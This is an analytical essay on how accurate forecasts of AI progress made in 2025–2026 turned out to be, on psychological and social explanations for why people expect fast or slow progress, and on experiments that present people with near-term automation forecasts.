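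The other mistake was about logarithmic scales, on which equal steps stand for equal multiplications. On such a scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. If a model scores 2% on a new test and the score doubles every six months, it gains only two points in the first six months. Extending that gain in a straight line gives 12% after two and a half years, but five doublings give 64%. The doubling has to stop before the score reaches 100%, so scores on a test typically rise slowly, then quickly, then level off. People who look at a test while scores are rising slowly can easily conclude that AI is making no progress. Scores on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 94% in less than two years.

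Forecasts of acceleration happened to do well over these eighteen months, which is a short period. They had looked less accurate in the summer of 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) reported having thought it plausible that AI would reach a time horizon of eight hours at 50% success by August of that year, which it did not. Progress on METR's tasks was about 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps.

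Forecasters can also overcorrect. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By March she thought this was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. METR's November figure was 27 hours, which makes the January forecast look more reasonable than it did in March. That figure came from harder tasks, though, so it doesn't settle which forecast was closer.

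### The surprise in mathematics

In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences estimated when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, about 28 years earlier than that, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about whether the equations for flowing liquids and gases can break down.

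Researchers' forecasts hadn't been getting more accurate, either. In the 2023 survey, they expected such a solution in 27 years, around 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys like this may attract researchers who are unusually optimistic about AI. If so, the typical researcher would have given an even later date.

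LEAP asked an easier question, whether AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2027 and a 60% chance by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt was one of the few people who predicted the breakthrough. Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

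A forecast of 10%, or even 7%, can be reasonable even if the event then happens. AI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could therefore have been a fluke, but by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Sceptics who thought language models could only repeat known mathematics were wrong.

### People who were right, or expected too much

Some forecasters had seen much of this coming. Epoch AI reviewed the predictions for 2025 that 421 people made in a survey by AI Digest. Their median forecasts for the end of the year were mostly close:

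| Benchmark | What it tests | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research tasks (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |

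These people were far from typical. AI Digest had recruited them mainly through X and its newsletter, and most who worked on AI were early in their careers. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Their forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect, though people with such views are often accused of believing hype. Todd's forecast, made months later, was lower even though it was for a date a year further away.

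Forecasters who expected such machines by 2030 made bolder predictions about benchmarks than the rest, but were about equally accurate overall.

Forecasters also underestimated one of the dangers. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating from "medium" to "high" for the risk that its models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and OpenAI did raise it. A model could be rated "high" for giving meaningful help to people with only basic training, even if it couldn't invent new weapons. Many had argued that models would struggle to invent new weapons, and they seem to have been right.

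The heads of AI companies have made some conspicuous mistakes in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 well-known predictions. By August 2026 it had settled five and marked four as missed:

- Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in 2025.
- Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.
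- Hinton said in 2016 that AI would outperform radiologists within five years and that people should stop training new ones.

The one success was Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. The score of one in five is low partly because the site deliberately picks the "loudest" predictions, and bold predictions get more attention than careful ones. The site also marks a prediction that comes true a year late as wrong. Todd suggests allowing for lateness, which would have worked better than ignoring company leaders' predictions. He reckons that someone who assumed that whatever the leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

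The sceptics' long-range predictions are harder to grade. The computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks human-level AI is about a decade away, and Demis Hassabis forecasts AGI in five to ten years. The same site still lists both predictions as pending.

### How *AI 2027* is doing

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI taking over coding and then AI research during 2027, and becoming superintelligent soon afterwards. Most of its authors expected this to take longer. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo thought 2027 was the most likely single year but had a median of 2028, and other members of the team had later medians. The post suggests treating the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that AI had only about a one-in-five chance of moving faster.

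*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compares the speed of actual AI progress with the speed in the AI 2027 scenario. If something takes 12 months in the scenario and 16 in reality, reality is moving at 75% of the scenario's pace. The paper estimates that the pace in 2025 was about 65%. The scenario had AI scoring 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by the middle of that year, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than in the scenario, while AI sped up research less than the scenario predicted.

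By August 2026 the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). The political predictions had been less accurate. As far as Lifland and his co-authors could tell, China had not merged its AI projects into a single national effort, and the leading American companies were less secure than the story had predicted.

In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given such a large speed-up less than a 4% chance. METR's estimate is uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by anything from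 1.3 to three times the historical rate. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because, according to Naam, Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence from its report.

Naam's own comparison makes the scenario look much less accurate. The tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time were 111 times as long in *AI 2027* as inside OpenAI, and 114 times as long as inside Google. Exponential growth can turn a delay of months into a huge ratio, but at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 111 amounts to a delay of about two years. *AI 2027* was only 19 months old when Naam wrote, so a delay can't be the whole explanation. The companies' figures probably describe messier work than METR's tests, on which *AI 2027* based its forecasts.

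Kokotajlo has also changed his own forecasts a great deal. He forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than give up AI for coding. In April 2026 he moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026), and by August he had moved it to November 2027. A forecast that changes by two years in less than a year is a poor basis for any plan that depends on the exact date.

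In 2021, before AI 2027, Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", a forecast that Collier (2026) reviewed with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. His forecasts were better on the technology than on what institutions would do with it. He foresaw AI agents, and he expected hundreds of millions of people to be talking to chatbots by 2026, which was too few. He wrongly expected a flood of AI propaganda that would split the internet along political lines, and he thought companies would build chip factories faster than they did.

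### How the choice of questions affects the verdict

Most of the forecasts that underestimated AI progress were about benchmarks, which need clear tasks that a computer can mark. AI tends to improve fastest on such tasks because developers can train it on them. Naam calls this a selection bias. A forecaster who greatly underestimated progress on FrontierMath might have been right about office work, for which nobody has a comparable score to check.

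Cotra's forecasts for 2026 covered a wider range of tasks. She chose five that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she gave about a 20% chance. She reviewed them in August in Planned Obsolescence (2026). Of the easier five, AI had played a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old, solved the hardest problem in the 2026 Olympiad and probably made a simple video game. It looked likely to make a four-minute film by December, but it was unclear whether it could organise a children's birthday party. Of the harder five, AI had arguably produced mathematics good enough for a top journal, but it was nowhere near able to plan a wedding for 100 guests.

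Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities look more accurate than that suggests. They implied about four successes from the first group and one from the second by December, and there had been roughly three and one by mid-August. She had predicted slower progress in mathematics than occurred, and was about right on the party and the wedding. She also noted that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI, so even this list may overstate AI's abilities.

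How accurate the 2016 survey of 352 researchers seems depends on which milestones are checked. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the survey's forecasts for 32 milestones, ranging from writing school essays to folding laundry, with events up to 2022 and judged them "just right" overall. The experts would seem to have predicted progress that was too slow if only essays were checked, or too fast if only laundry was.

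Graders can also turn a forecast about ability into one about jobs. AI Forecast Ledger marked Hinton wrong because the number of American radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That increase refutes his advice to stop training them, but it is weak evidence about whether AI could read scans as well as they did. Similarly, the site rejected Altman's prediction about agents joining the workforce, while *AI 2027* received a "fairly accurate" from its own team for a passage that described AI in 2025 as working more like an employee. Self-grading may explain part of the difference, but the two passages also called for different evidence. Coding agents had become popular with programmers, and few other workers had anything like them.

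A count of hits and misses also can't show how good a set of forecasts was without knowing how likely each prediction seemed at the time. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its predictions since 2018, with 33 correct, 13 partly correct and 23 wrong. That record could be excellent for daring predictions or poor for safe ones. The tournament and LEAP avoid this problem by collecting probabilities or numerical estimates in advance.

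### Capability, revenue and the wider economy

People who expected AI capabilities to improve slowly were mostly wrong. Superforecasters, AI researchers and most LEAP panellists underestimated near-term progress in mathematics and programming, and the forecasters who did best had expected fast progress from the start. The evidence against slow-progress forecasts is much weaker for long, messy projects that depend on judgement. Someone who predicted in 2025 that AI would soon be excellent at exams but still unreliable at running a project has been mostly right so far.

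Even forecasters who were enthusiastic about AI underestimated its revenue. Those in Epoch AI's review expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025. It reached $30.4 billion. Annualised revenue projects a year's income from the current rate of sales. The survey had given participants an outdated starting point, but that explains only part of the error. Many assumed that sales would double or triple in a year, while they actually grew about 4.8-fold. Even tripling from the correct starting point would have produced only $19.2 billion.

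AI revenue again exceeded forecasts in 2026. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of the year, and they had reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* forecast only $38 billion for its leading company in September, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by December may turn out to be too high. High revenue shows that customers will pay for AI, but not that the companies make a profit or that the customers get their money's worth.

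The cautious forecasters have been right so far about the wider economy. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. People who believed in fast progress often agreed. Todd wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while, and Kokotajlo predicted in a 2021 essay that AI would not have raised economic growth by 2026. National totals can hide changes in particular jobs. People with a year's experience or less made up 7% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies in late 2025, down from 15% in 2023. Some LEAP panellists attributed this drop to AI and others to general economic conditions.

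Enthusiasts also overestimated how much the public would care. Epoch AI's forecasters expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6% did. *AI 2027* made the same error, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls its biggest, though the update suggests that the measure may have been a poor one and that people may notice AI more than they did a year ago. *AI 2027* had assumed that public concern would rise as AI became more capable, but although AI improved about as much as expected, most Americans still named other problems as the most important.

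## How people come to expect fast or slow progress

Experienced forecasters underestimated AI progress, so the public's low expectations may need no special explanation. Writers on AI have still proposed several: people may be unable to picture steady doubling, or may have tried only poor chatbots. The press may have misled them, the prospect of rapid progress may frighten them, or they may believe what their political side believes. Most of these ideas come from research on other subjects, and few researchers have tested whether these ideas explain how quickly people expect AI to improve.

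### Trouble with doubling

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate a quantity that keeps doubling, by picturing its growth as nearer to a straight line. In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue rising series of numbers. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, restated the result as a formula. If the true series is *y* = e^(*bx*), each step multiplies the last number by e^*b*. People's answers fitted a multiplier of α × e^(β*b*), with α at 1 or slightly above and β usually below 0.2, which means that people multiplied at each step but usually used less than a fifth of the true exponent.

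In the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so five steps after 148 the series reaches about 22,000. Someone with an α of 1 and a β of 0.2 would multiply by only about 1.2 at each step and answer about 400.

More data didn't help when Wagenaar and Timmers gave 128 psychology students in Leiden three, five or seven points from the same curves. Students who saw three points gave answers about three times as high as those who saw seven, apparently because the big jumps between points made them willing to write down a big number. Frequent releases of AI models could similarly lead people to expect less progress, since each model looks only a little better than the last, but this is a guess.

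Suppose the best AI model has a time horizon of one hour, and that horizon doubles every 3.6 months, which is METR's latest estimate of the doubling time. The table compares this with linear growth and with METR's older estimate of a doubling every seven months.

| Months from now | Doubles every 3.6 months | Gains one hour every 3.6 months | Doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
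| 3.6 | 2 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 7.2 | 4 | 3 | 2.0 |
| 10.8 | 8 | 4 | 2.9 |
| 14.4 | 16 | 5 | 4.2 |
| 18 | 32 | 6 | 5.9 |

The fast doubling and the straight line are indistinguishable after 3.6 months, but after 18 months the fast doubling gives 32 hours and the straight line gives 6. The older doubling rate also gives about 6 hours, so a person who forecasts that figure may understand doubling but be using an out-of-date rate.

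The best evidence that the bias affects political opinions comes from the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans in late March 2020, when cases were doubling every three days. In the first, participants guessed the number of cases on each of the past five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth by 45.7% on average.

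The other two studies tried to correct the mistake. In one, half the participants first read three sentences warning that many people wrongly imagine steady growth. In the other, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then forecast the total 15 days ahead. Half of them had to forecast in three-day steps, and their final forecasts were 173% higher than the other half's. In both studies, the people who got help also supported social distancing more. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, a German study, likewise found that teaching people about exponential growth reduced the bias and raised approval of the restrictions.

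These experiments give some support to the delay argument, because correcting people's expectations changed what they wanted the government to do. But Lammers and colleagues suggest that their corrections may have worked where earlier attempts failed because the virus was a personal threat that filled the news. They also measured only people's immediate opinions, not whether anyone stayed at home.

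The way growth is described also affects how fast people expect it to be. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, told 227 Swiss university students about a disease with 974 cases and asked how many there would be in 30 days. The correct answer was about a million. Students who read that cases grew by 26% a day gave a median answer of 15,000, while those who read that cases doubled every three days, which is the same rate, gave 256,000. In the first group 90% guessed too low, compared with 67% in the second. Most students in both groups also expected the others to guess too low, so knowing about the bias did not eliminate it. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends on graphs and found that a logarithmic scale reduced the error. METR reports doubling times, the format that led to better guesses in the Swiss study.

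None of these experiments was about AI. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI "may be another example of humanity not understanding the exponential function", and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) attributes repeated underestimates of AI to "exponential blindness". Neither tests the idea. Todd's admission that he misjudged logarithmic growth is better evidence, but it comes from only one forecaster.

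The bias also can't fully explain the public's answers in LEAP. A straight line from the best model's time horizon in April 2026 through the public's median forecast for that December would reach eight-hour tasks in the spring of 2029, but the public's median forecast for reaching them was 2037. Many people seem to have expected progress to slow down rather than continue in a straight line.

Expecting a slowdown can be sensible. Many things that grow exponentially for a while then level off, as epidemics do when they run out of people to infect. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and calculated that growth had already passed its fastest point. Its stated aim was to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast of its own. The Foundation for American Innovation treated the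 paper as an amusing case of exponential blindness, because OpenAI and Anthropic released models the same day that were still on the exponential trend. METR's later measurements suggest that the paper was wrong about the timing. But it had considered exponential growth, since it fitted both kinds of curve to the data before choosing the S-shaped one.

### What people know and what they have tried

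Enthusiasts often say that doubters have only used free or old models and would change their minds if they tried the best ones. Impressions of AI do go out of date. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon grows about tenfold in a year, so someone who gave up on a chatbot last winter knows little about what the best systems can do now.

The Future of Life Institute's survey has the most direct evidence on the role of knowledge. The survey, reported in the polling firm Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), tested 2,000 American adults with 16 questions about what AI could already do. To score well, people also had to know what AI could not do, such as run a successful company. They then said whether they thought anyone would develop "expert-level AI", which works independently and matches skilled humans across a wide range of tasks, and "superhuman AI",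 which far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work.

| Group | Expect expert-level AI | Expect superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| High score on the test | 86% | 77% |
| Moderate score | 74% | 66% |
| Low score | 59% | 54% |
| Claim advanced or expert knowledge | 71% | 59% |
| Claim a basic understanding | 76% | 70% |

People who knew more about today's AI were much more likely to expect powerful AI to arrive later, but people who only said they knew a lot were not. This may explain why self-rated knowledge hardly predicted the dates people gave in Sweden. The only significant link Fors Connolly and colleagues found there was that people who rated their knowledge highly expected uncontrollable superintelligence slightly later.

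The American result has three weaknesses. Anyone inclined to credit AI with abilities will get many of the test questions right, so the test partly measures the belief it is supposed to explain. The alternative to expecting expert-level AI was to think something would prevent it, and that could be a government ban as well as a technical failure. Finally, the comparison concerns whether such AI will exist, not how soon.

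People with high scores for AI knowledge used AI about as often as everyone else, although 29% of low scorers had never used it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) compared people who used AI many times a month with people who had not used it in the past month. In the summer of 2026, 29% of the heavy users expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next ten years, compared with 9% of non-users. In the spring, 72% of heavy users and 31% of non-users had expected it to help medical research. Heavy users were more hopeful about AI, but they did not expect more disruption from it, as 57% of them and 58% of non-users expected harm to jobs.

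It is also unclear whether not using AI causes low opinions of it or results from them. Verasight's *2026 Predictions Report* found that 37% of non-users avoided AI because they distrusted it, so the low opinion can come first. Regular use doesn't teach people much about the technology either. In April 2026, YouGov found that 41% of daily users knew what "LLM" (large language model) stood for, compared with 34% of all Americans. Annenberg asked how often people used AI but not which model they used, so its figures can't show whether free or outdated models cause low expectations.

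Not having heard about AI explains less than it once did. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who had heard or read "a lot" about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 48% in February 2026, when only 3% had heard nothing.

People may also notice that AI is improving but give it no credit. In 14 experiments with 10,556 participants, the psychologist Ed O'Brien found that people dismissed partial improvements as "all the same" when they fell short of a complete change, according to the abstract that Lewis (2022) reprints in *Pro and Con*. Someone who wants a chatbot to make no errors might similarly still consider it "unreliable" after its error rate falls from 20% to 5%. However, O'Brien studied efforts to reform, so the finding may not carry over to AI.

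### Accounts of "word guessing"

In June 2025 Tyler Austin Harper wrote in The Atlantic that language models produce text by making "statistically informed guesses" about which word comes next, and do not think. The journalist Kelsey Piper replied in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) that such accounts are "highbrow misinformation". Joseph Heath coined the term for climate claims that are rarely technically false but always misleading.

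Piper objects that Harper described only the start of a model's training. A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. Piper installed GPT-2, an old model with only this training, and typed "who was the president in 1880". GPT-2 continued the sentence with invented history instead of answering the question. Developers also train modern chatbots to follow instructions, then use reinforcement learning to favour accurate and satisfying answers. Piper thinks almost all of the intelligent behaviour comes from these later stages.

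One reader answered that Harper was correct, because every language model still predicts tokens and gets most of its information from the first stage of training. The reader is right about the mechanism, since a finished chatbot gives each possible next token a probability, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. But later training changes what the probabilities mean. They start as estimates of what would come next in human-written text, and end up favouring responses that received high rewards. Predicting one token at a time also puts no obvious limit on how hard a problem the model can solve.

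Piper's demonstration is weaker than her general point because GPT-2 is far smaller than today's models, as she partly concedes, so the comparison mixes the effects of later training and size. Her more practical evidence is that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, set up GPT-2 on her laptop within five minutes while, in another window, it was rewriting parts of a video game and fixing the resulting crashes. One reader had found AI no faster than working by hand on a large software project. Another agreed with Piper about word guessing but complained that people were treating the failure of that argument as proof that superintelligence was near. Piper herself says that a person can stop describing AI as word guessing and still doubt that it will have dramatic effects on employment.

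Piper offers no data on whether such articles lower people's expectations. The closest test is an experiment by Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* In it, 718 Americans read several pages about language models or recommendation systems, described in either human-like or plain terms. The human-like version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions such as whether AI would match human doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years.

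The wording made almost no difference. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on every outcome except whether AI would match teachers, where it was inconclusive. This counts against the idea that a few loaded words change what people expect. But the plain version was not dismissive, and it still mentioned the models' "runaway success". Hou and colleagues measured the effect of a single sitting, whereas a magazine reader may see the phrase "stochastic parrot" for years.

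In Piper's experience, whether people take AI seriously depends mostly on whether their work has led them to use it, and less on the press. She finds that programmers, economists and analysts are impressed because they have seen AI do things they knew were hard, while journalists and sociologists are mostly scornful. This fits the survey evidence on knowledge, but it is one journalist's impression of the people she meets.

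### Fear, money and status

If people doubt AI progress because it frightens them, as Rosenberg's grief explanation implies, then frightening them more should make them expect less of it. Hou and colleagues happened to test something close to this. They gave a further 97 people alarming articles, including a warning that AI may soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards these readers thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. Their combined answers about AI replacing human workers barely changed, and the data were seven times as likely if there was no change as if there was one.

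That result is evidence against the grief explanation, though not strong evidence. The combined measure mixed what people thought AI could do with what they wanted, such as whether they would prefer an AI doctor. The separate questions about ability produced no clear result. The articles also described AI as extremely powerful, which could have raised expectations by as much as fear lowered them.

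Surveys also fit the grief explanation badly. In the Bryson Gillette survey, high scorers were the most likely to expect superhuman AI, and 79% of them thought the risk of human extinction was a good reason not to develop it, compared with 48% of low scorers. Most of the Swedish sceptics also doubted that AI would bring medical breakthroughs, which people have no reason to dread.

People are more pessimistic about employment overall than about their own jobs, which may be reasonable even though it looks like a better case of comforting self-deception. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviewed surveys from Europe and North America and found that people generally expected AI to increase unemployment, while most did not think it would replace them in the next few years. In the Annenberg surveys, 58% expected AI to harm employment, but only 29% were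 worried about losing their own job or hours. Much of that gap exists because 30% of those asked about their own job were not working. Among the rest, about 41% were worried. AI could also harm employment while most workers keep their jobs, so both answers may be correct.

Fear might affect what people pay attention to without changing what they believe. Someone who accepts that AI is dangerous can stop reading about it, and this would not show up in a survey of expectations. Some of the American voters who thought extinction likely but did not treat AI as a priority might have reacted this way.

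People who believe in fast progress can have motives as well. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes Altman's faith in "Moore's Law for everything" and argues that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, treats exponential growth as beyond doubt. Both men have money and reputations at stake. But tone doesn't show that self-interest produced a confident belief or that grief produced a dismissive one.

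A fairer test is to compare forecasters with different stakes in AI. LEAP's superforecasters gave an earlier date for eight-hour software tasks than its experts, some of whom work for AI companies. If self-interest were the main cause of short timelines, the experts should have given the earlier date. This doesn't rule out self-interest in any particular executive's forecast, but it shows that people with no product to sell can also expect fast progress.

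People who doubt rapid AI progress also have interests at stake. Piper points out that journalists owe their careers to unusual skill at writing, and that AI still writes worse than some of them. A columnist who finds AI's prose poor may be protecting their status or accurately judging the task they know best, and readers cannot tell which from the column.

### Party, education and trust

Democrats and Republicans disagree mostly about whether they like AI and what to do about it. The first row of this table comes from Bryson Gillette's autumn 2025 survey, and the others come from Annenberg's summer 2026 survey.

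| View | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect expert-level AI to be developed | 73% | 72% | 84% |
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the country | 15% | 22% | 11% |
| Expect AI to harm jobs | 66% | 50% | 57% |
| Think the government has regulated AI too little | 80% | 58% | 61% |

Democrats and Republicans differed by 22 percentage points on regulation but by only one point on whether expert-level AI was coming. If left-wing magazines have been teaching their readers to dismiss AI, Democrats in general had not adopted that view by late 2025. This could change. In March 2020, Lammers and colleagues found that conservatives underestimated the growth of the coronavirus more than liberals did, after President Trump had played down the virus. American party leaders have not yet split so clearly over how fast AI is improving.

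Education and income matter slightly more than party. Among Americans, 80% of college graduates and 72% of others expected expert-level AI, as did 82% of people in households earning over $100,000 and 67% of those in households earning under $50,000. In Sweden, people with higher education had 2.56 times the odds of being optimists rather than sceptics. Yet among Swedes who gave dates, neither education nor gender was significantly related to any of those dates. Education seems to affect whether people expect AI to bring much change, but to have little to do with when they expect it. Education and income are even less reliable predictors of approval. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) notes that earlier surveys found no consistent link between either one and attitudes to AI.

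Distrust of technology companies could in principle explain much of the doubt about their forecasts, since Dreksler and colleagues found only low to middling trust in the companies to govern themselves. The little evidence available suggests otherwise. When Bryson Gillette asked who should decide whether and how to develop expert-level AI, low scorers, who were the least likely to think the companies building it would succeed, chose those companies more than any other body, while high scorers preferred international scientific organisations. But people may leave a decision to a company without believing its forecasts, so a survey would have to ask about both to settle the matter.

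### Which explanations have the best evidence

This ranking reflects how well the evidence connects each explanation to what people expect of AI, not how well it works elsewhere.

| Rank | Explanation | Tested on expectations of AI? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Knowing what AI can already do | Yes, in a survey | Large difference, but the cause is unclear |
| 2 | Exponential growth bias | No, borrowed from number series and epidemics | Strong experiments, but the public's forecasts were slower than a straight line |
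| 3 | Education and party | Yes, in surveys | Small difference by education, almost none between the two main parties |
| 4 | Descriptions in the press | Partly, in one experiment | Human-like wording had little effect; dismissive accounts remain untested |
| 5 | Fear of the prospect | Partly, in the same experiment | Alarming articles did not lower expectations |
| 6 | Money or status | Only by comparing groups of forecasters | The group with less at stake expected faster progress |

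The order of the first two is debatable. The experiments on exponential growth show cause and effect, which the survey of knowledge does not. But the survey has the advantage of being about AI, at least until somebody repeats the experiments with time horizons in place of coronavirus cases, which would be easy to do.

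## Experiments that tell people advanced AI is near

Correcting people's forecasts of the coronavirus in March 2020 made them more willing to support social distancing. Similar experiments on AI and automation have mostly had smaller effects. People who read that machines will soon take over more work tend to accept part of the message, and some worry more. Their support for new policies changes less reliably, and there is little evidence about what they do afterwards.

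### Job losses in 2026, 2030 or 2060

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran the most direct test in March 2024 and published it in The Journal of Politics. They randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected machine learning and robotics to replace people in many professions, including software engineering, legal clerking, teaching and nursing. The first of these groups read that this would happen in 2026, the second in 2030 and the third in 2060. The fourth group read no forecast. Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own jobs and other people's, said how worried they were about losing work, and rated several policies.

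According to the study's abstract, which UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reprints, forecasts with earlier dates generally did not make people more concerned about job loss or more supportive of a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups and compared them with the fourth, they found that reading any forecast raised concern about unemployment caused by technology but did not change support for the policies.

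UC Merced also published a longer summary, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), which is inconsistent about worry. It says in one place that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which contradicts the abstract, and in another that only the 2060 forecast raised worry significantly. Even if the second statement is correct, the 2060 forecast may not have worried people more than the 2026 forecast. Each group had about 610 people, so the margin of error on a comparison with the control group was roughly 0.11 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely answers spread around the average). If the 2060 forecast raised worry by 0.12 SD and the 2026 forecast by 0.10, only the first result would count as significant, though the two are practically the same. With three dates and several outcomes, one significant result could also be luck.

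The experiment was too small to rule out modest effects on support for policies. If about two thirds of the control group supported a measure and a forecast raised support by four percentage points, an experiment of this size would detect the increase only about one time in three.

### Why the early dates had so little effect

Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found the 2060 forecast more credible than claims of imminent disruption. A few months later, Fors Connolly and colleagues surveyed Swedes, most of whom thought AGI would never arrive. Someone who believes that has little reason to be alarmed by a predicted date two years away.

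Other Americans may have ignored the 2026 forecast because they already expected something similar. In the 2023 AIMS survey, the median American who gave a date expected AGI within two years. People would react weakly whether they disbelieved the forecast or already agreed with it, and Menon and Zhang acknowledge that they did not test how credible participants found the forecasts. They could have told the two explanations apart by asking participants beforehand when they expected such AI, and afterwards whether they believed the forecast.

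Reading the forecasts hardly changed people's estimates of when job losses would come, although the university's summary mentions a slight shift towards earlier dates. The result is good evidence that a short text with a date in it is a poor way to build support for preparation. Because the experiment barely changed people's expectations, it is much weaker evidence that those who really came to expect advanced AI by 2030 would still want the same policies.

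The study is also nearly three years old. Extending METR's seven-month doubling time back from March 2025 puts the time horizon of the best models in March 2024 at under 20 minutes, compared with 27 hours now. A forecast for 2030 now has more evidence to support it, so more people might believe it. But 2026 is almost over and machines have not replaced teachers and nurses, so anyone who remembers the earlier forecasts has a reason to distrust a new one. Repeating the study with new dates would show which effect is larger.

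### Automation and the demand for policy

Zhang had already run three experiments in which the information did change people's beliefs. In "No Rage Against the Machines", published in the proceedings of a 2022 conference on AI ethics, Americans learned how automation threatened jobs. According to Ladreit's *Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (2022), this corrected their views of the threat to American jobs but did not change their preferences on redistribution, immigration or trade. Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019) quotes Zhang's conclusion that awareness of automation did not increase support for policies to prepare workers. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reported that these policies included the retraining programmes experts consider essential.

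These experiments partly fill the gap that Menon and Zhang left, because they changed a belief without changing support for preparation. But they date from before ChatGPT, and participants probably pictured automation as factory robots.

Ladreit looked for the reason in an experiment with 2,977 Americans in August and September 2022. The sample was matched to the population on age, income, education and other characteristics. Everyone read an article about a food manufacturer that was laying off 20% of its workers. The control group was given no cause for the layoffs, while the other groups read that machines would take over part of the production. Participants then rated six policies, including retraining, financial help for people who lost their jobs, and higher taxes on firms.

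Blaming machines did not increase support for government intervention. People who read about machines worried more about American jobs in general, but did not think their own occupations were more likely to be automated. They were also more likely to think the firm's decision was justified. Voters who see automation as a fair business decision that harms only other people have little reason to demand a new programme.

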